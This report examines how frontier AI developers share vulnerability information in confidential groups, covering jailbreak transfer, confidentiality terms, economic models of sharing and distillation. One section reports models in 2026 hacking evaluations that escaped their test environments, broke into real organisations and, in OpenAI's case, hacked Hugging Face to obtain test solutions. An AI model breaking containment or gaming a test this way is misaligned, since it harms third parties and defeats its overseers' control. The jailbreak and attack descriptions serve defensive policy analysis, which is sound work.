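# How AI developers share information about vulnerabilities in vetted groups, and how confidential it stays

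## What AI developers share and what keeping it confidential means

Frontier developers, the companies competing to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to use closed groups to share information about their models' weaknesses. These groups admit members by stated criteria and expect them to keep what they learn within agreed limits. The information covers flaws in the models, attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the main such group.

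A typical case begins with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A safety team at one company finds a set of prompts that makes its model assist with a cyberattack. The prompts don't exploit anything specific to that model, so they probably work on rival models too. The company can fix its own safeguards and tell no one, or it can warn its rivals, either individually or through a group they all belong to. It can also tell a government agency or publish its findings, which would inform everyone, including attackers. Once it tells anyone, it depends on the recipients to handle the prompts as it wants.

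Discoveries like this seem to be common. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a 2026 opinion piece in AI Frontiers, cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of forbidden request) in two out of four frontier models. The researchers combined simple techniques that anyone can look up. The piece argues for better reporting channels, so its authors have a stake in the problem looking large, but developers would face the decision regularly even if the true count were a fraction of that.

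### Model flaws and software flaws

A model vulnerability is a flaw in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak exploits such a flaw. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary software, such as an operating system or a web browser. An AI model may be very good at finding software vulnerabilities, but they are in other people's products, whose makers have to fix them.

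Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, compared the two kinds of flaw after a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials in July 2022. A model's weaknesses come from the interaction of its training data and training algorithm, so a developer can rarely predict them before training or test every possible input afterwards. Fixing them may require retraining the model, which is expensive and can make it worse at legitimate tasks, and sometimes no full fix exists. An attack that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For instance, wearing sunglasses makes a face-recognition system less accurate, but few people would call that an attack.

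These differences affect how long the details of a vulnerability need to stay secret. A software flaw needs less secrecy once the maker has issued a patch and users have installed it, because it is then much less dangerous. A model vulnerability may never reach that point. Musser and colleagues expected developers to leave models with known flaws online and to reduce the risk rather than remove its cause. In that case, the details stay useful to attackers for as long as the model is in service. The workshop's participants nevertheless saw no need for separate procedures for AI. They thought existing cybersecurity tools, including the rules for disclosing flaws, could be extended to cover most cases.

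Project Glasswing, a prominent closed scheme of 2026, deals only with vulnerabilities in software, not flaws in AI models. Anthropic gives selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws in critical software. The partners also share information and working methods with one another, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mistakenly described the findings as flaws "in the AI model".

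### Four ways of passing on a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three practices that people often treat as one. Coordinated public disclosure, long established in computer security, should be treated as a fourth.

| Practice | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular harm | Among several parties, who both give and receive | Collective learning and prevention |
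| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from a company to a public authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | During an incident, in real time | Depends on the case | Containment, repair and recovery |
| Coordinated public disclosure | After a discovery, with a delay before publication | From the finder to the affected developers, then to the public | Time for repair, then public knowledge |

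A single jailbreak can involve all four. When the company in the example warns its rivals about the prompts before anyone has misused them, it is sharing information. If criminals later use the prompts and the damage crosses a legal threshold, the company must report it to an authority. Meanwhile, its security staff carry out the incident response, perhaps with outside lawyers and forensic consultants. In coordinated public disclosure, whoever found the jailbreak tells the affected developers privately, gives them time to prepare, and then publishes.

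Voluntary sharing and incident reporting create different expectations of secrecy. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum argues that it quickly loses value once participants fear that regulators, competitors or courts will use the information against them. An incident report, by contrast, is meant to inform an authority. The Forum therefore warns against sharing schemes in which taking part triggers a duty to report, because companies would respond by sharing less. It wants companies to share near-misses and minor anomalies voluntarily and file formal reports only for events that meet a clear definition. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the Forum added that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its members are the companies that would have to file such reports, so narrow reporting duties would suit them. Regardless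 of that preference, telling rivals about a flaw and reporting it to a regulator are separate acts, and doing one does not accomplish the other.

The idea of coordinated public disclosure came to AI from the handling of "zero-days", software flaws that are not yet public and that defenders have had zero days to prepare for. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described the custom of telling affected parties before publishing and asked whether AI needed the same norm. They left open whom the finder should notify, how much notice to give, and what would count as a patch for an AI system.

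AI Frontiers complained that outside researchers still lack effective channels for reporting jailbreaks to developers. Developers have had more success sharing jailbreaks with each other. The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms. It does not say whether those firms heard before the public did, so it is unclear how much time they had to prepare.

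### What "confidential" can mean

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. The report gives no numbers. It describes the arrangement as a "secure, confidential exchange", but "confidential" can mean four separate promises.

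Content secrecy means that nobody outside the group learns the information. Source anonymity means that nobody, or at least no recipient, learns who supplied it. Restricted use lets recipients know everything but limits what they may do with it. An embargo forbids publication until an agreed date so that recipients have time to prepare fixes.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sorts incidents involving AI systems by whether the public knows of them and whether the account is anonymous. A company can publish an account of a failure without giving its name, or give its name to a small group that tells no one else. The paper raises the concern that a company risks its reputation by sharing an incident, while others learn from it without taking that risk. It suggests that a neutral third party, bound by a non-disclosure agreement, collect the reports and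 remove identifying details.

The jailbreak case shows how far the promises can come apart. Suppose that the company which found the prompts, the originator, shares them with its rivals on these terms:

- The working prompts stay inside the group permanently.
- Nobody reveals which company found them.
- Recipients use them only to test and repair their own safeguards.
- Nobody publishes anything about the flaw before 1 June, after which members may describe it in general terms.

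An engineer at one recipient then sends the prompts to a contractor who helps test its safeguards. The contractor doesn't know where they came from, uses them only for testing and publishes nothing. Content secrecy has failed, even if nobody meant any harm, because someone outside the group now has the prompts. The other three terms still hold.

Anonymity can fail even if every recipient keeps the prompts secret, uses them as agreed and respects the date. The prompts may contain traces of the originator's own testing tools, or a recipient may recall that one rival changed its safeguards a week before the warning arrived. Such guesses are easier in small groups. In a group of six companies, a recipient with no clues has a one-in-five chance of guessing the originator, and one good clue may be enough to identify it.

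A recipient can breach the limit on use entirely within its own firm. For example, its sales department could run the prompts against competing models, learn which models fail, and tailor its pitch to a large customer, without mentioning the prompts or knowing who found them. Of the four failures, this is probably the hardest for the originator to notice, because no document leaves the firm and nothing appears in public.

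The embargo fails if a recipient publishes a general account of the flaw in mid-May, even if it includes no prompts and names no source, because attackers then know where to look while some developers are still working on their fixes. News that a jailbreak exists can also do damage without any technical detail. AI Frontiers reports that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

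A measure that secures one of these promises may do nothing to secure another. Removing the originator's name does not stop recipients from passing on the prompts, and a strict embargo does not stop a sales department from using the information privately. A company told that a group is confidential therefore needs to ask which promises the group makes and for how long.

Anthropic changed the confidentiality terms of Project Glasswing in May 2026. The initial terms kept each finding within the partner organisation that had made it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that partners could now pass findings to other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to the norms of responsible disclosure. The change replaced content secrecy with something closer to an embargo. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters,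 added that the new terms let partners disclose their involvement in the programme, which can be kept confidential separately from their findings.

The Frontier Model Forum has revealed less about its terms. It has not published the agreement that its members signed in March 2025, but it has said that sharing is restricted to member firms and that recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. Those statements describe restricted use and some degree of content secrecy. The Forum mentions neither anonymous contributions nor embargoes in the three updates listed on its web page, *FMF Information Sharing*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement provides for either.

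### From cybersecurity to the Frontier Model Forum

The model for these groups is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, a body through which firms in one sector exchange information about threats. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI developers try something similar, mainly for dangerous capabilities such as automated hacking. They discussed the disclosure of flaws in the models separately. Developers would share the most hazardous results only with organisations that met certain criteria, which might include having established security routines or accepting random inspections by other members or by a third party whose oversight the group accepted. More people could then study a hazard than any one company employs, without the results becoming public. Brundage and colleagues left several questions open, including how to judge whether an organisation deserves trust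 and how rivals could come to see cooperation as worthwhile. They also warned that companies might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their commercial interests.

In April 2023, five years later, Musser and colleagues reported that organisations which noticed vulnerabilities in AI systems, or attacks on them, still rarely told anyone else and had no specialised, trusted forum where they could do so with protection. Several participants from industry and government said that they would benefit from regular exchanges, but that bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers stood in the way. That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), gave it the task of setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on responsible disclosure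 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* described a process, then in development, for frontier developers to share vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities along with ways to mitigate them, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* mentioned a pilot with other AI developers. An agreement was not signed until March 2025, twenty months after the founding. The Forum's staff spent roughly the last year of that time working out with the members' experts and lawyers what competitors could tell one another and under what legal protection.

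## Why a rival's weakness is worth knowing and why firms hold back

The argument for warning a competitor about a flaw has three premises: the same flaws recur across developers, because companies build their models in similar ways and buy services from the same suppliers; a developer that receives a warning can act on it before attackers do; and the warning does not help attackers more than defenders. If these hold, an industry that pools its findings is safer than one in which each company has to find the same problems alone. But each company does best if it receives the others' warnings without sending any, so it may not gain by contributing.

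### How often flaws recur

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes the clearest public example of a flaw common to many developers. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, relays vulnerability reports to the companies concerned. Two people had each reported a jailbreak to it. One jailbreak worked on eight services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and the other worked on seven of the eight. Nearly identical wording succeeded on each service, which the center took as a sign of a systemic weakness, although it rated each jailbreak as low in severity by itself. An earlier notice, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), covers a single product. The flaw may have been particular to ChatGPT,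 or nobody may have tried it elsewhere.

Laboratory studies give a better idea of how often a jailbreak found on one model works on another. Zou and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration of this transfer in 2023, and later work has shown that it happens only sometimes. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that success depended on how strong the jailbreak was against the first model and how similarly the two models represented text internally. Transfer improved when the researchers trained one model to imitate the other, so similarity seems to be a cause of transfer.

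Whether an attack transfers between models also depends on its type. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks through a model's ordinary inputs, which can transfer, from attacks on its internal representations, which do not. This is bad for developers, because outsiders who use a commercial model can normally reach only its inputs.

In recent tests, jailbreaks carried over from one model to another failed more often than they succeeded. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, gives an average success rate of about 43 per cent for the attack that transferred best. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports 21 per cent in preliminary tests of attacks carried over from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to commercial ones. Commercial models sit behind filters whose details are private, so the 21 per cent figure measures the whole product and is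 weak evidence about the model itself.

Even the lower rate could justify a warning. Suppose one company in a group of six finds a jailbreak, and each of its five rivals independently has a 21 per cent chance of having the same flaw. The chance that at least one rival has it is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69 per cent. If each rival's chance is 43 per cent, the result is about 94 per cent. The calculation is crude, because the published rates count successful attempts rather than vulnerable companies. Similar models also tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that a flaw affects either several rivals or none. Still, a recipient can test a set of prompts with little effort, so warnings can be useful even if some don't apply.

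### What a warning changes

The CERT Coordination Center's handling of the two jailbreaks shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a warning worked. The center contacted most of the developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, so most developers had 50 days to prepare and X had 17. According to the center, various companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But the only company statement in the notice is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture and promised to keep improving its protections. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had sent no statement.

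Model vulnerabilities often have no complete fix, so a developer warned of one may have to settle for adding a filter, watching its traffic for prompts that exploit it, or delaying a launch. A company can take even these partial measures only if it knows what to look for.

How much a warning helps attackers depends on what they already know. Telling rivals about a jailbreak that is circulating on public forums gives attackers nothing new, but if only the originator knows about it, every recipient is another possible source of a leak. Attackers may also find a flaw without a leak. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* points out that they can look for weaknesses in freely available models and try the results on larger commercial ones. Keeping quiet about a flaw that transfers only delays its discovery, and nobody knows for how long. The case for sharing is strongest for flaws that outsiders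 could easily rediscover and weakest for those that took unusual skill or privileged access to find.

### One faulty test environment, four developers

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed, one after another, that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of how well the models could hack. The developers had deliberately removed or reduced the usual safeguards for these tests. Most of the incidents had the same cause, but the public did not learn this for about seven weeks.

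OpenAI disclosed first, and its case differed from the others. Its models were taking an internal test without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to find the test's solutions. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already alerted staff on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

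OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three involved an environment supplied by Irregular, which builds and runs such tests for several developers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July.

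Irregular's other customers had the same problem. On 29 July it notified OpenAI of an incident in its tests, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's admission on 5 August. Google's incidents dated from May but became public only on 18 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had confirmed that the breaches in its tests at all four companies were part of one issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

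| Developer and test | How the developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal test | Its own security team, 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, Irregular's environment | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's environment | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | By the end of August |
| Meta, Irregular's environment | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August |
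| Google, Irregular's environment | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September |

The private warnings in these accounts went from a supplier to its customers. The accounts include no warning passed directly from one developer to another or through the Frontier Model Forum, though a confidential warning might leave no public trace. The warning that demonstrably led a competitor to act was OpenAI's public statement, and Anthropic found its own incidents within three days of it. This is good evidence that a developer can act on a warning, at least when the problem lies in its testing arrangements and not in the model itself.

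A private channel would probably have saved little time here, because a group can share only what one of its members has noticed and recognised as important. OpenAI published a day after it connected its models to the break-in. The alert on 27 June came more than three weeks earlier, but staff who saw no reason to stop the test were unlikely to see a reason to alert competitors. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review.

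The case also shows that developers can share a flaw for reasons unrelated to their models. Four developers had the same weakness because they used the same supplier, and an agreement that covered only model vulnerabilities would have missed it. Irregular was better placed than any single customer to see how far the problem extended, but it was slow to disclose this publicly. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the company had declined to say whether there had been incidents beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, out of respect for their own processes. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought its incidents did not warrant public disclosure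 because they had not harmed the affected companies.

### Why each firm would rather receive than give

Economists studied this reluctance two decades earlier, when the US government was encouraging companies to join ISACs. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Each firm wants to minimise *P* × *L* + *x*, where *x* is its spending, *L* is its loss from a breach and *P* is the probability of one. *P* falls as the firm spends more. It also falls as the other firm spends more, if that firm shares what it learns.

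Some illustrative numbers show where the trouble starts. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that each firm would spend 100 if it were alone, and that sharing lets half of each firm's spending protect the other as well:

- If both share, each spends about 67 and gets the equivalent of another 33 from its partner, so both have the protection of 100 for two-thirds of the price.
- If firm A stops sharing while firm B continues, B has to spend the full 100. Half of that still protects A, which now needs to spend only 50. A has saved 17 by keeping quiet.
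- If B stops sharing too, both are back to spending 100.

Gordon and colleagues proved that without additional incentives, the only stable outcome is that neither firm shares anything, even though both would be better off if both shared.

They also found that sharing can make breaches more likely. A firm that receives help may cut its own security spending so much that its security gets worse, but its total costs still fall because it saves more than it expects to lose. In one of their examples, spending drops from 1.70 to 1.56 and the probability of a breach rises from about 0.00185 to 0.00194. Their calculation leaves out harm to people outside the group. This is a serious omission for AI developers, because much of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

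As a remedy, they propose that the group charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each firm would care about its partners' breaches as much as its own. But the group would have to verify those losses, which is difficult for stolen customer records and probably impossible for a jailbreak whose damage is spread among strangers.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately ignored the possibility that a firm might profit when its rival suffers a breach, though they acknowledged that such profits would by themselves discourage sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, focus on competition between two firms, which decide how much to invest in security and how much to share before setting their prices. Sharing exposes a firm to "leakage costs", the customers it loses if news of its breaches gets out. It also reassures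 the other firm's customers, who expect the partnership to improve security.

In this model firms share some information but never all of it, largely because Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that the first bit of sharing raises profit and the last bit lowers it. More surprisingly, sharing becomes more valuable when the products are close substitutes. A firm that shares strengthens demand for its rival's product, so the rival can raise its price, which reduces the pressure on the first firm to cut its own. Competition lawyers may object to this benefit. Sharing by one firm also encourages the other to share.

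Customers can often switch from one AI model to another, so Gal-Or and Ghose give some reason to expect more sharing among frontier developers than Gordon and colleagues would. But the benefit depends on customers trusting a company more because its rivals share with it. If a rival's sharing reduced demand instead, the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model would share nothing. Customers can't see what members of a closed group share, so any such trust has to come from the companies' announcements, which a company can make while contributing very little.

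### Reciprocity and the cost of a leak

Companies in a standing group meet repeatedly, which changes their incentives to share. Suppose two developers each find one flaw per round. Sending a report uses staff time and legal review worth 2 units, and the report is worth 10 to the receiver. If both send, each gains 8. If only one sends, it loses 2 and the other gains 10. In a single round, each developer does better by 2 if it withholds, whatever the other does.

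Now suppose the game continues, and each firm sends reports until the other withholds one, after which it never sends another. A firm that keeps cooperating gains 8 in every round. If *w* is the weight it gives a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now, its total is 8 + 8*w* + 8*w*² + …, which equals 8/(1 − *w*). A firm that withholds gains 10 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when 8/(1 − *w*) ≥ 10, or when *w* is at least 0.2. Firms should therefore keep sharing unless they are extremely impatient or expect the group to collapse.

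A risk of leaks can undo this. Suppose that each report has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, and that a leak costs the sender 100. The expected loss is 10, so sending a report now costs 12 in total. The report is still worth only 10 to the receiver. Two firms that faithfully exchange reports both lose 2 in every round, and no amount of patience can rescue an exchange that loses money each time. The required weight is the cost of sending divided by the value of receiving, so it rises steadily with the chance of a leak:

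| Chance of a leak | Expected cost of sending | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 8% | 10 | 1.0 (nothing left to gain) |
| 10% | 12 | No weight is enough |

The numbers are invented, but a leak could plausibly hurt a company fifty times as much as sending a report does. A company that remembers the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 would want the chance of a leak to be very low before it described a flaw to anyone. Whether a real group can keep the chance that low depends largely on how many people see each report.

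The example also assumes that the two developers find flaws equally often. Suppose instead that one finds three flaws for every one its rival finds. Even without leaks, it gives up 6 per round and receives 10, and the weight it needs rises from 0.2 to 0.6. At five to one, it gains nothing. The companies with the best safety teams, whose reports would help the others most, therefore have the weakest reason to take part, unless they value a safer industry for its own sake or fear that a rival's disaster would bring regulation on all of them.

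Reciprocity is also weaker in practice than in the example, where each firm can see when the other withholds a report. A real developer usually can't tell whether a rival that shared nothing this month found nothing or withheld what it found. It may therefore punish an honest partner after a quiet month, or keep rewarding one that shares almost nothing.

### What happens to outsiders' reports

Much of what developers know about flaws in their models comes from outside researchers' reports, which seem to stay with the company that receives them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum. They found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors,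 even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

The comparison examined how reporting systems work and did not poll developers, so it could easily have missed a confidential exchange. Anthropic's and Google's systems and one of OpenAI's two forms make some provision for sharing and coordination. The consultations took place between June and August 2025, only months after the Forum's members signed their agreement. The finding is therefore compatible with the exchanges that the Forum has since reported, but it suggests that developers did not routinely pass outside reports to competitors.

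As a result, whoever finds a flaw is left to warn everyone. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models has to report it separately to each developer, on forms with different questions and, across the 12 systems, between 7 and 53 fields. If the researcher tells only one company and that company keeps quiet for competitive reasons, the others remain exposed. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that sends one report to as many developers and coordinating bodies as the researcher selects. They have an interest in showing that such a tool is needed, but it does avoid the incentive problem, because an independent researcher loses no customers when a second or third developer fixes its model. The tool can't avoid that problem when a company discovers a flaw in its own model, since only that company can decide to report it.

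## What an agreement covers, how the information may be used and who may be told

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 lets each company decide whether to share information. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 calls it a voluntary agreement that "enables" signatories to share, and the Forum has announced no duty to do so. As far as outsiders can tell, a signatory could keep every flaw to itself and still receive the others' reports. The agreement specifies which information a company may share and what recipients may use it for, but the Forum has not published its rules on whom recipients may tell. The labels that computer-security groups use show what such rules must cover.

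### Who signed, and what they may share

The signatories are the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called the arrangement a "side agreement" in his June testimony to a US House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Signing it therefore seems to be separate from joining the Forum, so non-members could apparently sign it too. DeepSeek, Mistral and X are not members, although the CERT Coordination Center's notice on the two widespread jailbreaks concerned all three.

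The Frontier Model Forum lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share an attacker's identity, the method of attack, or technical traces that help others recognise the same attacker.
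- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum also limits the agreement to matters unique to frontier AI, and says its purpose is to manage key risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus clearly qualifies, while one that gets it to write insults fits the definition of a vulnerability but has little to do with that purpose.

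Software vulnerabilities mostly fall outside the categories an agreement covers. A model's ability to find them may still be a capability of concern, so its developer could share that the model has this ability without sharing the vulnerabilities themselves.

The break-ins of summer 2026 only partly fit the categories. The models' success at hacking is evidence of a capability of concern. But the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment was an ordinary configuration mistake, not a flaw in a model or a problem unique to frontier AI. The categories don't clearly cover it, though a company could probably justify mentioning it as background to the incident.

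Reports on capabilities are likely to be the most commercially sensitive. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can plan and carry out a cyberattack unaided, rivals learn how advanced its work is and perhaps how soon it will have a new product. A jailbreak report is likely to be less sensitive because it reveals a defect that rivals' models may also have.

### Nine permitted uses

The agreement deals with this danger by limiting how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. The brief states the limits in general terms, so the examples of excluded uses in this table are inferences from its wording.

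| Permitted use | What it allows | What it appears to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving detection of attacks; compiling profiles of attackers and the traces they leave | Using those profiles to win business |
| Safe development of models | Changing how a model is built to make it safer, including generating training examples that close known safety gaps | Training on the shared material to make a model more capable in general |
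| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures for safety and security incidents | Planning for ordinary outages or bad publicity |
| Model evaluations | Designing automated tests and trial attacks that identify or reduce safety and security risks | Ranking rivals' models for a sales presentation |
| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against known methods of attack | Adding restrictions that serve only a commercial purpose |
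| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluation possible | Research aimed at better performance |
| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures directly related to AI safety and security | General business or legal strategy |
| Monitoring and detection | Improving systems that notice anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse | Studying customers for marketing |
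| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and repairing gaps in the recipient's own systems | Looking for gaps in a competitor's systems |

The limit to a recipient's "own systems" rules out the earlier example of a sales department that runs shared prompts against competing models, which also has the wrong purpose. Most real cases would be less clear. When a developer trains its model to resist a rival's jailbreak, the model becomes safer and easier to sell to cautious customers. The wording doesn't seem to forbid commercial by-products if safety is the aim, but nobody outside the company can observe its aim.

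Knowledge about capabilities is even harder to confine. Suppose developer A reports that its next model can find serious software flaws without human help. Developer B's evaluators may use this to design a test for their own models. If B's product managers hear of it and bring forward a launch because of it, they have used the information outside the nine permitted uses, perhaps without noticing. The best protection is to keep the report away from product managers. The Forum says its narrow scope allows it to bring together the teams that work directly on technical solutions. This may help, but the Forum has not said whether members must keep shared reports within those teams.

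The list of uses also does not specify who may carry them out. Safety research may serve to "enable independent capability and safety evaluations", but independent evaluators are outside the company, and the Forum restricted sharing to member firms when it announced the agreement. A member could presumably use the information to build a better test and give the evaluator the test without the original report. It is unclear whether the member may do so if the test contains the working prompts.

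### What the Forum reports about the first year

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had used the agreement to exchange vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information had supported the firms' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum said it had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These resources include guidance on how models should answer such prompts in biology and computer security, and datasets for testing whether models follow it.

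By May the Forum was making a stronger claim, writing that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and that the results were "promising". It did not describe any of the improvements. It had earlier described the sharing as supporting the firms' efforts, and the stronger wording may reflect three more months of results or just a different choice of words.

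Both accounts come from the organisation that runs the exchange, and neither contains a count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) has a page on information sharing, which gives no figures either. The statement that member firms have shared information would be true whether all six contributed every week or two supplied nearly everything. Since each firm has an incentive to receive information without sending any, the number of contributing firms would be more informative than the number of reports.

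Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should prioritise meaningful, actionable information over volume. This is a reasonable argument against judging the exchange by its number of reports, but not against every measure. The Forum could publish what share of reports led a recipient to change its safeguards, and how long the changes took, without describing any flaws.

Four important things remain unpublished:

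- The text of the contract. Outsiders have only the Forum's summaries, so they cannot check the exceptions or how long the obligations last.
- The handling rules, such as who inside a member firm may open a report, whether contractors may see it, and when recipients must delete it. The Forum says it has written protocols and policies but has not released them.
- The sanctions, if there are any, for a member that misuses or leaks information.
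- The volume of sharing, in total and by member.

The closest thing to a public handling rule is a scheme the Forum published in March 2025 for the results of biological safety tests. It divides results into those suitable for the public, those suitable only for trusted experts, and those a company should keep private. The Forum has not said whether the same divisions apply under the agreement.

The group may also grow. In February the Forum announced that it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this expansion and was exploring what it might share with governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no later update on information sharing as of 10 September 2026. The Forum's announcement *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which invites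 public comments until 21 December 2026, does not mention the pilot either. Separately, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the signatories hope to launch a new safety standards body by early 2027.

The rating framework could make the exchange more useful. It scores jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of capabilities they affect, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. A company that receives many jailbreaks needs a ranking of this kind to decide which to fix first. The ease-of-discovery score could also help the sender decide which jailbreaks to share. But the framework is preliminary, and the Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors would rate the same jailbreak similarly.

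### Distillation data as a hard case

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model against that company's terms. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment, and most of the remaining detail came from unnamed people. Two days after the news broke, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, welcomed it as a plan that the three firms had announced. That overstates how much they had said in public.

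In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a cheaper "student" model to imitate them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to collect useful answers. The distiller may try to get the teacher to write out its full reasoning, which companies usually hide from users. The distiller may also ask it to correct samples of reasoning or explain how it would grade someone else's answer. A simpler method is to generate ordinary questions and answers in bulk.

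Each of these methods also has innocent uses, so developers can rarely identify a distiller from a single conversation. They can look for suspicious volumes and patterns of requests, but a distiller that divides its requests among several companies will look smaller to each of them. Pooled data could reveal the whole campaign, but it could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags an academic researcher as a distiller and the others trust its judgement, the researcher may lose access to several leading models at once.

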